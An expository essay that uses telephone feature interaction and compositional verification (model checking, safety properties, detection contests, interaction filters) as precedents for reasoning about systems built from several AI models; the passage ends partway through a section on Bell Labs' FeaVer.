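# Feature interaction and assume-guarantee verification as precedents for systems built from AI components

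## Features, components and two kinds of specification

Feature interaction is a problem that telephone engineers met once computers ran their exchanges. Two functions that each worked alone could misbehave when a customer had both. Assume-guarantee verification is a family of computer science methods for proving something about a whole system by checking its parts one at a time. Both deal with the difficulty that engineers have to divide a large system to build it, and what they establish about the parts may not hold for the whole. This difficulty has returned with software that connects several AI models, because the builders know each model mainly through its score on a test.

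### Features and the rule that joins them

Pamela Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999), written at AT&T, defines a feature as "an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose". Call forwarding and voice mail are examples. (In machine learning, "feature" has an unrelated meaning: an input variable of a model, such as a patient's age.) Computer-controlled switches made features possible in the 1960s. Phone companies liked features because they were easy to add and change, and because different customers could subscribe to different ones.

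Zave writes such a system as B + F1 + F2 + F3, where B is the base system, here the plain telephone call, and each F is a feature. The plus sign stands for a composition operator, the rule for combining separately described parts into one system. Combining the same parts under a different rule can produce a system that behaves differently.

Zave's example is a set of features for handling a busy line. One forwards the call to a colleague, and another offers voice mail. Each feature's description has an action, a condition that enables it, and a priority. When a line is busy, the composition operator applies only the action of the enabled feature with the highest priority. If both features are enabled and forwarding has the higher priority, the caller reaches the colleague and voice mail does nothing, although its own description specifies that it should answer. This is a feature interaction,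 because one feature changes how another behaves, and it is what the designers wanted. Without the priority rule, whoever added forwarding would have had to change voice mail's enabling condition from E1 to "E1 and not E2", where E2 is the enabling condition for forwarding. Zave stressed that the interaction was intended because most of the literature treated every interaction as a fault.

A component is a part that engineers build and test separately, whether ordinary code or an AI model. A feature is a unit of what the customer gets, and it need not correspond to a single component. Call forwarding in the 1990s, for example, ran across equipment from many manufacturers and networks. But combining features causes much the same problems as combining components, and software engineers often use the two words interchangeably when they discuss those problems.

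Each component has an interface, which defines its inputs and outputs and the form they take. For example, a component that takes a photograph and returns a sentence can connect to any other that accepts sentences. The interface doesn't determine whether the sentence is a good one, so a separate statement, called a specification, defines which outputs or behaviours count as correct.

### Right or wrong on every input

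*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses "the most boring non-ML system we can think of", a program that computes taxes, as its example of a well-specified system. One module computes a person's adjusted gross income, a second computes the deductions, some of which depend on the income bracket, and a third writes the text of the tax return. For any set of inputs, the return is either correct or wrong. A single wrong result on a valid input is a bug, and nobody would accept a program that produced correct returns for only 98% of its users.

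This strictness lets an engineer find the faulty module. Suppose the deductions on a tax return are wrong. The engineer checks each module against the input it actually received. If the deductions module received the wrong income but computed the right deductions for that income, it is correct, and the fault lies in the income module. The strictness also ensures that correcting one module never makes a correct system incorrect.

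Repairing one module can expose an older fault in another. If the income module reports 5,000 too little and the deductions module also grants 5,000 too little, the errors cancel and the taxable amount is correct. Once someone repairs the income module, the return is wrong. The same module-by-module check finds the remaining bug in the deductions module.

A specification can be written as a relation S(x, y), meaning that y is a correct output for input x. A module f meets its specification if S(x, f(x)) holds for every valid x. Suppose f's output is passed to a second module g, which also meets its own specification on every valid input. If f's outputs are all valid inputs for g, then g will produce a correct output for any of them. We can therefore establish this property of the pair by checking each module separately.

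Engineers constantly rely on specifications to change one component without rethinking the others. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) describes a database engine in which one component parses a query, a second, the optimiser, looks for a fast way to carry it out, and a third executes the plan. The optimiser may change how long the query takes but must not change the answer. This rule lets a team replace the optimiser without rethinking the parser.

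Real software is messier than the tax program. Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that engineers almost never see the formal specifications described in textbooks, and instead have informal documentation that covers part of the behaviour, or nothing in writing. But engineers can usually supply a specification when one is needed. If two teams disagree about whose module is at fault, for example, they can work out what each module was supposed to do.

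### Right most of the time

Machine-learned models are much harder to specify. Developers often use machine learning because nobody can write down the rule. For example, there is no formal definition of a good photo caption, so people judge the captions, and they disagree. Even when each answer is clearly right or wrong, nobody expects a model to be right every time. Kästner and colleagues remark that a developer may be happy with 30% of answers correct on a hard problem, while on another problem 99% is "okay but not great".

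So developers accept a model on other grounds: it succeeds on, say, 95% of test inputs. This is a statistical specification, a statement that a component succeeds at a certain rate on inputs drawn from a certain distribution. In symbols, the requirement that S(x, f(x)) hold for every x gives way to

Pr[S(x, f(x))] ≥ 0.95, with x drawn from a distribution Q.

Nobody can predict which 5% will fail. A wrong output therefore doesn't prove that the model has violated its specification, which makes it harder to identify the component at fault. There is also no assurance that repairing one component will improve the whole system. In an image-captioning system that Kästner and colleagues discuss, correcting one model's output made the final caption worse.

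The distribution Q matters as much as the success rate. Suppose again that f feeds g, and that g is right on 95% of inputs drawn from its own test distribution. In the combined system, g receives f's outputs instead, and these may be exactly the cases on which g is weak. As Kästner and colleagues put it, accuracy "does not compose nicely". The step that worked for the tax modules relied on a guarantee for "every valid x", which a success rate does not provide.

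Randomness does not explain this, because a specification can be exact about a system that behaves at random. Stoica and colleagues make the point with a standard model of a queue with a single server. If customers arrive at random at an average rate λ and the server deals with them at an average rate μ, the server is busy a fraction λ/μ of the time, and a customer spends 1/(μ − λ) in the system on average. With eight arrivals an hour and a server who can handle ten, the server is busy 80% of the time and a customer spends half an hour in the system on average. These figures follow from the description of the queue. An AI model's 95% accuracy has to be measured on a sample because it doesn't follow from any such description. If the model got 950 of 1,000 test inputs right, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%, and it applies only to inputs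 like those in the test.

With language models, the request itself can also be vague. Stoica and colleagues distinguish a statement of what a task should accomplish from a description of how to verify the answer. "Solve x³ − x = 0" supplies both, since anyone can substitute a solution back into the equation. "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" supplies neither. It doesn't specify the means of transport or rule out Venice, California and Paris, Texas, and a person who has to ask probably cannot check the reply. Developers can now force a model's output into a fixed format, but this does little to make the content of the answer more certain.

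In practice, the two kinds of specification differ in degree. Ordinary programs often have weak specifications, and developers know more about their models than an evaluation score. They know the purpose, the training data, and perhaps a fairness requirement that they can state formally. But developers could fill a gap in a tax module's specification with enough effort, whereas nobody knows how to do this for a captioning model.

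### Systems made of several models

A compound AI system is, loosely, any system that combines several model calls, tools or other components to do one task. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, describe it as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C is the set of other components, such as search tools and memory, and D is the design that connects them. D corresponds to Zave's plus sign but is much vaguer than her priority rule. The formula lists the parts of a system but doesn't include a way to calculate how the whole will behave.

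A humanoid robot that sorts car parts is a current example. In November 2026, Parada (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the overall workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix. Hansen and Xu explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the second version of the reasoning model plans a task in steps, can call tools such as Google Search, and hands the movements over to "any given lower level" action model. The interface is therefore general,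 but that does not show whether a particular pairing performs well.

The robot had a 96% success rate on the sorting task, which DeepMind measured by running the two models together. The action model's scores on single tasks vary widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, lists 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Nobody could have calculated the factory result from these scores. DeepMind also did not disclose how many trials the 96% was based on. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would narrow to between about 95% and 97%.

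Systems with several models are common well outside robotics. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (Sens, Knopp and colleagues, 2024) examined 26 open-source applications in depth. Of these, 88% had more than one model, and 69% had some form of interaction between models. The most frequent form, in 15 applications, was only a choice among alternative models for the same job. In seven applications one model fed its output to another, and two applications combined the results of several models. The sample is small, but the researchers saw no systematic method for joining models, only ad hoc code. They also found that about two thirds of the functions in an average project, from a larger set of 2,928, had nothing to do with machine learning. A compound AI system is still largely ordinary software, to which the older techniques apply directly.

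### Checking everything at once

One way to avoid the problem is to ignore the division into parts and examine the assembled system. For ordinary software and hardware, the most thorough way to do this is model checking, where "model" means a description of the system, not an AI model. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis founded the method in the early 1980s and describe it in their 2007 Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states and the possible moves between them, and writes the required property in a logic that can express "always" and "eventually". A program then searches all the states. If the property fails, most such programs print a counterexample, which is a run that leads to the failure. Some engineers use model checking only to find these counterexamples.

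For example, two programs might share a printer. Each is idle, waiting or printing, so together they have nine combined states, and the one to avoid is both printing at the same time. The search starts with both programs idle and follows every possible move. If it reaches the forbidden state, the path shows the engineer what went wrong. If it runs out of new states first, the two programs will never print at the same time, however long they run.

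"The two never print at once" is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the idea exact. They treat a run σ as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of runs; a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. P is a safety property if every run outside it goes wrong at some identifiable point, after which no continuation β can put it right:

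if σ ∉ P, then for some i, σᵢβ ∉ P for every β,

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. Any violation therefore shows up in a finite run. "Every waiting program eventually prints" is different, and computer scientists call it a liveness property: however long a program has waited, it might still get its turn.

A success rate fits neither description because it measures the proportion of good runs among many, and no single run can satisfy or violate it. Safety properties can still apply to AI components. One example is "The agent never deletes a file outside its own folder", which one such deletion violates, however well the agent performs on average.

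The drawback of model checking is the number of states it may have to examine. A system of n parts with m states each can have up to mⁿ states, a problem known as state explosion. Ten parts with ten states each have 100 states in total when checked separately, but up to 10¹⁰, or ten billion, when combined. A program that examined a million states a second would need just under three hours to check ten billion. With twenty such parts, it could need about three million years.

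Clarke and colleagues recount how researchers came to verify larger systems by representing sets of states as compact formulas instead of listing each state. This technique could verify some systems with more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements raised the number past 10¹²⁰. Those successes depended on regularities in the circuits and protocols under study. In the worst case, the explosion in the number of states is unavoidable, on a standard assumption of complexity theory. Sifakis concluded that long-term progress required methods for inferring a system's properties from those of its components, of which assume-guarantee reasoning was the main one.

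Builders of compound AI systems have the same reason to want such methods, and an additional one. A large neural network has no small state diagram to search, and testing the assembled system covers only the combination tested. If one model is replaced, the old result may no longer apply. What can builders conclude about a whole system from facts about its parts? Software engineers have studied that question mostly with parts they could specify, so how much of what they learned applies to parts described by a success rate?

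## How separately correct telephone features misbehave together

Each telephone feature was a program with definite rules that engineers could specify, and a tester could check on a single line whether it followed them, but the features still misbehaved when combined.

### Features on a shared base

*Functional Paleontology*, a study of home telephone services over fifty years, found that telephone companies added features in bursts, each with its own mix of benefits and burdens. Bredereke (2004), in *On Feature Orientation and on Requirements Encapsulation Using Families of Requirements*, lists 38 features, from abbreviated dialling to time-dependent routing, in the first version of the Intelligent Network, the industry's standard scheme for adding features.

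In that scheme, the switch handles a call as a series of steps. When an event triggers a feature, the switch suspends the call, runs the feature's code and then resumes the call at almost any step. Programmers can therefore use a feature to change a call's course almost however they like.

This freedom led to unwanted interactions between features. Zave writes in *About Feature Interaction*, an overview of her research, that people in telecommunications have recognised the problem since the early 1980s. *Feature interaction*, a review of the field by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), traces much of the research to a series of workshops that began in 1992. By then the problem was slowing down the industry. In a 2003 talk, *From Architecture to Requirements*, Zave put the productivity of the organisation that wrote the software for one large switch at "1 line of code per meeting", presumably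 with some exaggeration. She said companies wrote detailed requirements for each new feature, superficial ones for the interactions, and none for the network as a whole.

### A second call to a busy line

Bob subscribes to two features. Call waiting lets him take a second call while he is on the phone. Call forwarding on busy sends a second call to another number, and Bob has chosen Dave's. The events are these:

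1. Alice calls Bob, and they talk. Neither feature does anything.
2. Carol dials Bob's number.
3. The exchange finds Bob's line in use. With no features installed, it would play Carol a busy tone.
4. Under the rules of call waiting, Bob should now hear a beep and be able to put Alice on hold while he talks to Carol.
5. Under the rules of call forwarding, Dave's phone should now ring.

If the exchange forwards the call, Bob can't answer it, and if it sounds the beep instead, Dave's phone doesn't ring. Calder and colleagues note that Bob doesn't get what he expected in either case.

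A switch's behavior depends on how it combines features. Braithwaite and Atlee (1994), in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, model features as layers stacked on top of the basic call program. Messages enter at the top, and each layer can pass a message on, replace it or absorb it. When the basic program finds the line busy, a busy notice goes down through the stack. If call waiting is above forwarding, it absorbs the notice and sounds the beep, so forwarding never receives the notice. If forwarding is higher and absorbs the notice, Dave's phone rings and Bob hears nothing. The result depends on the order of the layers, which perhaps neither feature's designer chose.

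It might be better to sound the beep first and forward the call only if Bob ignores it for ten seconds. But neither feature's rules contain this behaviour, so somebody has to write it for the pair. Apel, Kolesnikov and colleagues, in *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, call such additions coordination code and write the need for it as

CallForw ∧ CallWait ⇒ CallForw#CallWait,

meaning that any system with both features must also include a piece of code that belongs to neither.

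### A call to a screened number

The clash on Bob's line involved two features he had ordered himself, but features that belong to different people can also clash. Suppose Alice subscribes to originating call screening, which blocks outgoing calls to the numbers on a list, and her list includes Carol's number. Bob has call forwarding on busy, this time set to Carol's number.

1. Alice dials Bob. His number isn't on her list, so the screening feature lets the call through.
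2. The call reaches Bob's exchange, which finds his line in use.
3. Bob's forwarding feature redirects the call to Carol.
4. Carol's phone rings. If she answers, Alice is talking to someone whose number the screening feature was supposed to block.

The network could instead refuse to complete the call, but then Bob's forwarding fails. Calder and colleagues consider such interactions very difficult to detect, because the features may act at different stages of the call and at different places in the network. Neither Alice nor Bob has more than one feature here, so a company that tested each customer's set of features separately would find nothing wrong.

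### What counts as an interaction

Calder and colleagues give a formal version of what went wrong. Let F1 and F2 be features, each running on the basic telephone service, and let φ1 and φ2 be the properties that their designers require of them. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies", and ⊕ stands for combining the features. There is an interaction if

F1 ⊨ φ1 and F2 ⊨ φ2, but F1 ⊕ F2 ⊭ φ1 ∧ φ2.

In the screening example, φ1 is the safety property "no call that Alice makes reaches Carol", which a single such call violates. φ2 is "every call that arrives while Bob's line is busy goes to Carol". Each feature satisfies its own property when the other is absent. If Alice can call Bob while his line is busy, no way of combining the features can satisfy both properties, because the properties themselves conflict.

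Other interactions come from how the features work rather than what their users want. Apel and colleagues describe an e-mail system in which one feature encrypts messages and another forwards them automatically. Alice sends Bob an encrypted message, and Bob's computer forwards it to Carol. If Bob's computer doesn't have Carol's encryption key, it sends her the message in plain text. The programmers developed the two features independently, so the forwarding code doesn't check whether a message was encrypted. A version that fetched the missing key first would forward the message and keep it encrypted.

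Apel and colleagues add that a set of features interacts only if the full set violates the specification and no smaller combination within it does. Without this condition, Alice's speed dialling would count as part of the screening problem merely because she had it.

These formal definitions cover violations only, so they leave out the wanted interactions that Zave's broader definition includes.

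The same two features can also work or fail depending on the order of events. Bredereke's *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions* gives an example from a benchmark of 22 problem cases compiled by telephone engineers. To set up a three-way call, Alice must put the second person on hold before she dials the third, but nobody can put a 911 operator on hold. If Bob is in distress, Alice can connect him with 911 if she calls him first, but not if she calls 911 first. A tester who tried only the first order would miss the problem.

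### Eight causes

Zave names eight common causes of feature interaction and separately gives a long list of examples. Many of the examples fit more than one cause.

Some features make exceptions to more general ones. Quiet Time applies to every caller, telling them that the subscriber doesn't want to be disturbed and disconnecting them unless they say the call is urgent. Selective Call Forwarding applies only to chosen people, whose calls it sends to another number. In Zave's example, a subscriber has set up forwarding to make sure that a particular person gets through. That person calls but doesn't think the matter is urgent enough, so Quiet Time ends the call. Selective Call Forwarding should have taken precedence because it was the exception.

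People on the same call can also have conflicting goals. Suppose Carol blocks all calls from Alice, and Alice calls Bob, whose phone forwards calls to Carol. The forwarding feature replaces Alice's number with Bob's because Bob is responsible for the forwarded part of the call. Carol's blocking feature doesn't find Bob's number on its list, so her phone rings. Even if Carol blocks nobody, the replacement causes trouble when she misses the call and uses Call Return, because the system calls Bob's number, which forwards the call back to her.

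A third cause is that one condition may be treated in several ways. For example, a customer calls a sales department, and a feature picks Bob from the representatives on duty. Bob's mobile phone is switched off, so his personal voice mail answers. The customer would have been better served if the sales department's feature had tried another representative.

Features also compete for shared resources. The Call ASAP feature waits until two phones are both free, rings its subscriber and then rings the other person. If any step fails, it waits a short time and tries again. Suppose Alice and Bob both use it to reach each other. When both phones become free, both copies of the feature start at about the same moment, and each fails because the other has taken one of the phones. Both then wait and try again at about the same time. They can keep failing this way even though both phones are free between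 attempts.

The best-known example of an overloaded signal, one that means several things, is the "#" key. A traveller makes a credit-card call to a voice mail service and presses "#" as the service requires, but the credit-card feature treats the key as a command to end the call and start another on the same account. Bredereke had this problem with a Bell Canada calling card and a Meridian voice mail service at work, which required "#" after both the mailbox number and the passcode. Bell solved it by changing the card feature so that "#" ended the call only if held for at least two seconds.

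Older telephones could send few signals, so features often had to share them. Briefly pressing the hook could mean "add a third person" or "accept the waiting call". If a new call arrives just as Alice presses the hook to add someone, she may be connected to the new caller instead. Bredereke points out that a rule giving call waiting precedence settles what the switch will do, but Alice will still be surprised, because the switch changed its state before she heard the beep. He found 12 such mismatches between the system's state and the user's idea of it, in 8 of the 22 benchmark cases.

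Features can stay in use after the technology they were designed for has changed. One call waiting feature interrupts every channel to the person on hold, which made sense when calls carried only voice. But when someone on a video call switches to a voice-only caller, the picture stops along with the sound, although only the sound needed to stop.

The two remaining causes on Zave's list are protocols designed for two parties but used with more, and features that refer to a role that another feature fills. She expected internet telephony to relieve only one of the eight causes, overloaded signals.

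### When the interaction is wanted

Some features would be pointless without an interaction. Calling number delivery shows the caller's number on the other person's phone, and a blocking feature exists only to prevent this. Other features are more useful in combination. Bredereke mentions redialling, which saves more effort when the caller also dials a long prefix to reach a cheaper long-distance company.

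Zave describes a doctor who calls patients from home. An identification feature shows the patient the doctor's professional number instead of the home number. If the patient calls back after the doctor has left home, a feature called Find Me locates the doctor and the call gets through. The identification feature has changed which features handle the return call. If an engineer removed this interaction, the return call would go to the doctor's home and miss the doctor.

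The features alone don't always determine whether an interaction is good. If Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol, whether a call to Alice should go on to Carol depends on why they set up the forwarding. In one of Zave's two examples, Alice is on holiday and her secretary, Bob, is working temporarily at Carol's phone, so the call should go on to Carol's phone, where Bob can answer it. In the other, Bob is on holiday, Alice is borrowing his office, and Carol is Bob's secretary, so the call should stop at Bob's phone, where Alice can answer it. The forwarding settings and the incoming call are identical in both examples, and the switch has no record of the reasons for the forwarding.

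### Why old properties need not survive

Something that was true of a telephone system can become false when a feature is added. Logicians would call this non-monotonic, unlike ordinary logic, where a new axiom never invalidates an old theorem.

Let R(B) be the set of runs that the base system B can produce. If a feature F only rules out some of them, then R(B + F) ⊆ R(B), and any property that held for every run of B still holds without being checked again. If F only adds runs, then R(B) ⊆ R(B + F), and anything that could happen before can still happen. Bredereke observes that call forwarding both prevents calls to the original number and makes new calls to another number. Neither inclusion holds in that case, so the old properties are no longer guaranteed. On the plain telephone, a call to Bob's number never rings anyone else's phone, and anyone who dials his number while his phone is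 free reaches that phone. Unconditional forwarding makes both statements false.

A new telephone feature usually changes what the base system is supposed to do, unlike a repair to a module of the tax program. Earlier features may depend on the old behaviour, and their programmers had no reason to state that dependence because no other behaviour existed at the time. Calder and colleagues count the recognition that features are non-monotonic in this way among the main results of the formal research, though they judged that the research had not otherwise produced a clear solution.

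### Counting the combinations

If a new feature can upset any of the existing ones, engineers have to consider combinations of features. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. The 38 features of the early Intelligent Network make 703 pairs, and a hundred features make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. At an hour each, one engineer would need about two and a half working years to check the hundred features' pairs and about eighty to check their triples. Apel and colleagues give the number of combinations of two or more features as 2ⁿ − n − 1, which is about 10³⁰ for a hundred features.

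Zimmer and Atlee (2012) write in *Ordering Features by Category* that thousands of telephony features exist. A thousand features would form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples.

Even counting pairs of features underestimates the work, because a feature can interact with another copy of itself. In one of the benchmark cases that Bredereke discusses, Alice and Bob both have call waiting. Alice puts Bob on hold to talk to Carol. While he waits, Bob takes a call from Dave, which puts Alice on hold. When Alice switches back to Bob, she hears nothing. Each pair can also occur in several arrangements, with both features on one line or on the lines of two people who call each other.

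Researchers disagree about whether triples of features need to be checked. Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini, in *Optimizing Feature Interaction Detection*, proved that checking pairs is enough if each feature is a simple rule that performs an action when a condition holds. In their model, two features interact if one disables the other, or if running them in different orders leads to contradictory results. If running three features in two different orders gives results that disagree about some fact, one feature must make that fact true and another must make it false, so those two already conflict without the third.

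Their example is a metro train. One feature raises an alarm when there is smoke, a second applies the emergency brake when the alarm sounds on a moving train, and a third disables the brake in tunnels, where a burning train must not stop. All three features are involved when there is smoke in a tunnel, but only the two that control the brake conflict. An engineer can find this conflict by examining those two features with the alarm already on. With only those two installed and the alarm initially off, the conflict would not appear, because nothing would raise the alarm.

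The proof doesn't cover resources that can run out. Any two of three features may fit within the available memory or computing time when all three together do not, so it would be unsafe to assume that examining features in pairs is enough for a whole system. However, Apel and colleagues expect far fewer interactions to occur than are possible, since systems built from features would otherwise be unusable.

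### Features from many companies

All these calculations assume that somebody has a list of the features. A telephone company that ran its own network could at least try to keep one. In 1994, Braithwaite and Atlee were already worried about outside developers, who were unlikely to know the base system and its existing features well.

Deregulation then required the established companies to open their networks to competitors who wanted to sell services on them. Calder and colleagues expected services to become more numerous and more complex as a result, with many of them similar but not identical. Competition also pushed companies to release services quickly and keep the details secret. A company could still examine how its own services interacted with each other, but no longer how they would interact with a competitor's, because it had no description of the competitor's services. With new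 services appearing all the time, Calder and colleagues thought it would become impossible even to know which ones existed. They concluded that the network would have to handle interactions between different companies' services while calls were in progress.

Smartphones have extended this problem to apps. *WIFI* (Böhm, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), a set of workshop slides whose title stands for "What is a feature interaction?", describes an incident from 2012. One of the researchers had used Skype for years and a baby monitor app for months on the same Android phone. The monitor worked by making an ordinary phone call. After Skype updated itself, the phone began to ask before every call whether to make it through Skype. The monitor's call could not go through because nobody was beside the phone to answer the prompt except a sleeping baby. The researcher had tested the monitor carefully,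 and neither app was necessarily faulty on its own. The researchers ask which of 3.5 million Android apps interact, where anyone should document these interactions, and who is to blame for them.

### Beyond the telephone

Kästner and colleagues give an example from blogging software. One plugin replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and another replaces ":]" with a smiling face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag, so the weather plugin no longer recognises the tag and readers see "[:weather" followed by a smiling face. The plugins work in the other order, but it is hard to say what better specification either programmer should have written. A plugin that required the original post could not run after any other plugin, while one that allowed for arbitrary earlier changes could guarantee almost nothing about the result.

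In a car, cruise control, emergency braking and a component that uses map data may each output a different target speed. Each speed can be correct under that component's own rules, but the car can only travel at one speed.

In cars and blogs, features conflict over something an engineer can inspect, such as a speed setting or a piece of text. A smart home may have separate controllers for the heating, a ceiling fan and the windows, and these can interfere with each other without exchanging messages. The heater warms the air, the fan moves it, and it leaves through a window that another controller has opened. To specify fully how the heating controller affects the room's temperature, an engineer would need to know the layout of the house, the physics of the airflow and the behaviour of every other device. Kästner and colleagues quote the software engineer Michael Jackson on this difficulty: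 "the physical world has no compositionality."

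## Finding interactions before release

Telephone engineers could not study thousands of combinations closely, so they looked for cheap ways to discard most of them. Between 1995 and 1997 a European project called P509, whose members included Deutsche Telekom and France Telecom, set out a fixed sequence of work. As Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, describe it, engineers first filter the combinations with a quick, rough analysis and keep only the suspicious ones. They then analyse those in detail to detect real conflicts, and finally look for a solution to each. (A "service" here is much the same as a feature.)

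The sequence still relied on people. Calder and colleagues report that many researchers thought automated methods were only suitable for guiding a thorough manual analysis. Somebody has to decide whether an interaction is wanted, and that decision may depend on facts that no description contains, such as why Bob forwards his calls.

### A filter with one line per feature

Kolberg and Magill wanted a filter that needed very little information, because competing companies would not reveal how their services worked. They describe each service by the person whose line triggers it and by a "connection equation", which gives the connection the caller asked for and the one that results. In the earlier example, Alice screens her outgoing calls and Bob forwards his to Carol:

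- Bob's forwarding: (Alice, Bob) → (Alice, Carol)
- Alice's screening: (Alice, Carol) → (Alice, announcement)

The program flags the pair because forwarding produces the connection that screening intercepts. It doesn't need the numbers on Alice's list, because it treats a screening feature as always blocking the call.

The equations use the letters A, B and C instead of names, and the program has to try out who plays which part. Three people and an announcement can fill the four places in 4! = 24 ways, though the program skips some impossible ones. It then compares the two equations under six rules. Kolberg and Magill tried this on 12 services, which make 66 pairs and 1,026 configurations. The program flagged 95 configurations, just over 9%:

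| What the two services do | Configurations flagged |
|---|---|
| Both respond to the same call for the same subscriber | 54 |
| Each redirects the call to where the other redirects it from | 3 |
| One forwards a call, and the other sends the new connection to an announcement | 13 |
| One returns a call, and the other sends the returned call to an announcement | 5 |
| One forwards a call, and the other then calls the original caller back | 7 |
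| One returns a call, and the other forwards the returned call | 13 |

Kolberg and Magill studied the results more closely and found no interactions among the configurations the program had discarded. All 95 that it had flagged showed behaviour that could bother someone, though whether it did often depended on who the users were. For example, Alice calls Bob, whose phone forwards the call to a third person who is busy, and that person's automatic ringback later calls Alice. The call may puzzle Alice if the third person is a stranger, but not if that person is Bob's secretary.

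The filter missed no interactions, but Kolberg and Magill chose well-known services, and they concede that three of the six rules could be seen as aimed at just two of these, automatic ringback and an alarm call. The result is therefore little guide to how many interactions the filter would miss among unfamiliar services. Kolberg and Magill defend their choice by arguing that nobody can measure a method's misses without already knowing the right answers.

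The method also ignores time, so call waiting and automated callback, which redials a busy number once it is free, have identical equations even though they work differently. The study left out conference calls, groups of three services, and pairs made of the same service twice, so it did not cover the case in which two people with call waiting put each other on hold. But an engineer who adds a service writes only one new line, and the program checks all 66 pairs instantly.

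### Three formal ways to detect a conflict

The feature pairs left after filtering need closer analysis. Calder and colleagues group the formal methods by whether the engineer specifies the properties each feature must have, its step-by-step behavior, or both.

When engineers check properties alone, they write each requirement as a logical formula, and a program looks for contradictions. This can reveal conflicts before anyone has written code, such as the one between the requirements for Alice's screening and Bob's forwarding. But it cannot reveal conflicts that come from how the features work. In the e-mail example, "nobody sends an encrypted message on as plain text" is compatible with "Bob's messages go on to Carol". The leak came from the forwarding code, which the two formulas don't describe.

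An engineer working from behaviour alone describes each feature as a set of states and moves, combines the descriptions, and searches for behaviour that would be a fault in almost any system. Such faults include deadlock, in which no part can move, and non-determinism, in which two different moves are possible and no rule decides between them. The two copies of Call ASAP that keep seizing each other's phones would show up as an endless loop. The engineer doesn't have to guess beforehand what might go wrong, so Calder and colleagues think this approach may be the best suited to interactions that nobody predicted. But it can miss a combination that runs smoothly but does the wrong thing. For example, when Alice's call rings Carol's phone, the network isn't stuck and the call looks like any other.

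An engineer who writes both descriptions can combine the behaviours and check the result against both features' properties. This procedure follows directly from the formal definition of an interaction. It can catch the e-mail leak and the misdirected call, provided somebody has written the property that each one violates. Calder and colleagues found that nearly all the projects using this approach ran into state explosion, in which the number of states grows rapidly as behaviours are combined. Only a few could search every state, and many of the others examined selected runs, so they could miss conflicts in the other runs.

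Whichever approach engineers take, the result applies to a model rather than to the telephone network itself. A feature's description has to include both what the feature changes and what it leaves unchanged, and engineers easily omit the latter. Including too much implementation detail causes false alarms.

### The contests

In 1998 researchers held a contest to compare their tools on the same features. The organisers' instructions, published as *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000), gave entrants five months to analyse ten features and then about two weeks to analyse two more. Six contestants submitted entries.

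*Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking* (du Bousquet, 1999) describes a testing tool that a French team used to win a contest. The team built a simulated network with four users. The tool generated random sequences of actions that real users could perform, so, for example, nobody hung up twice without lifting the receiver in between. A separate program, the oracle, compared the network's responses with the properties the team had written for each feature. The 12 features gave 78 configurations of one or two features, and the team ran 10 to 20 sequences of 1,000 to 10,000 steps on each configuration.

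The team reported 83 interactions. The contest committee, which had its own list of valid interactions, rejected 14 of them and listed 19 others that the team had missed. Du Bousquet traces both kinds of error mainly to the properties. For example, a feature called Teen Line restricts outgoing calls during homework hours. The team took this to mean that the subscriber should pay for no calls in those hours, and reported a conflict when call forwarding added a charge. The committee had no such requirement. Many of the missed interactions involved hanging up, which ends a call under most features but not always under call waiting. The team had written no property about how calls end, because this was only implicit in the informal descriptions.

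The composition operator also affected what the tool could find. Suppose Alice has call forwarding and a feature that displays callers' numbers. When somebody calls her, the call goes to Bob, but the number appears on Alice's phone. When the team gave forwarding priority, the forwarding output hid the display message and this fault disappeared. When the team merged the two features' outputs without a priority, the tool found the fault. A tester whose operator differs from the real network's may therefore miss a real interaction or report one that can't occur.

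Du Bousquet then tried a model checker on 12 pairs of features. It ran out of memory or time on four of them. Random testing had found 12 interactions in the 12 pairs. The model checker found six of these and missed the other six, which were in the four pairs it could not handle. The computer had only 128 megabytes of memory, so a modern one would get further, but state explosion would eventually stop it too. Where the model checker did finish, it could prove that a property held in every run of the model, which random testing can't do. However, the team also proved one property that was false, because they had assumed too much about how users behave.

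The organisers of the Sixth International Workshop on Feature Interactions held a second contest in 2000 and encouraged entrants to look for interactions among three features. According to Fantechi and colleagues, nobody found three actions that conflicted only when all three were combined. This agrees with their proof about simple features, but a contest with a small set of features cannot show whether the same is true of other features.

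### A commercial telephone server

The contests used simplified features. At Bell Labs, Holzmann and Smith checked code intended for sale, a significant part of the call-processing software for Lucent's PathStar access server, which handled telephone calls and data. *Automating Software Feature Verification* (2000) describes their system, FeaVer. It kept a database of each feature's requirements and the latest result for each requirement. An engineer could start a check from a web browser, and a model checker ran it in the background. If the code violated a requirement, the engineer received either a chart of the messages leading to the violation or a trace through the source code.

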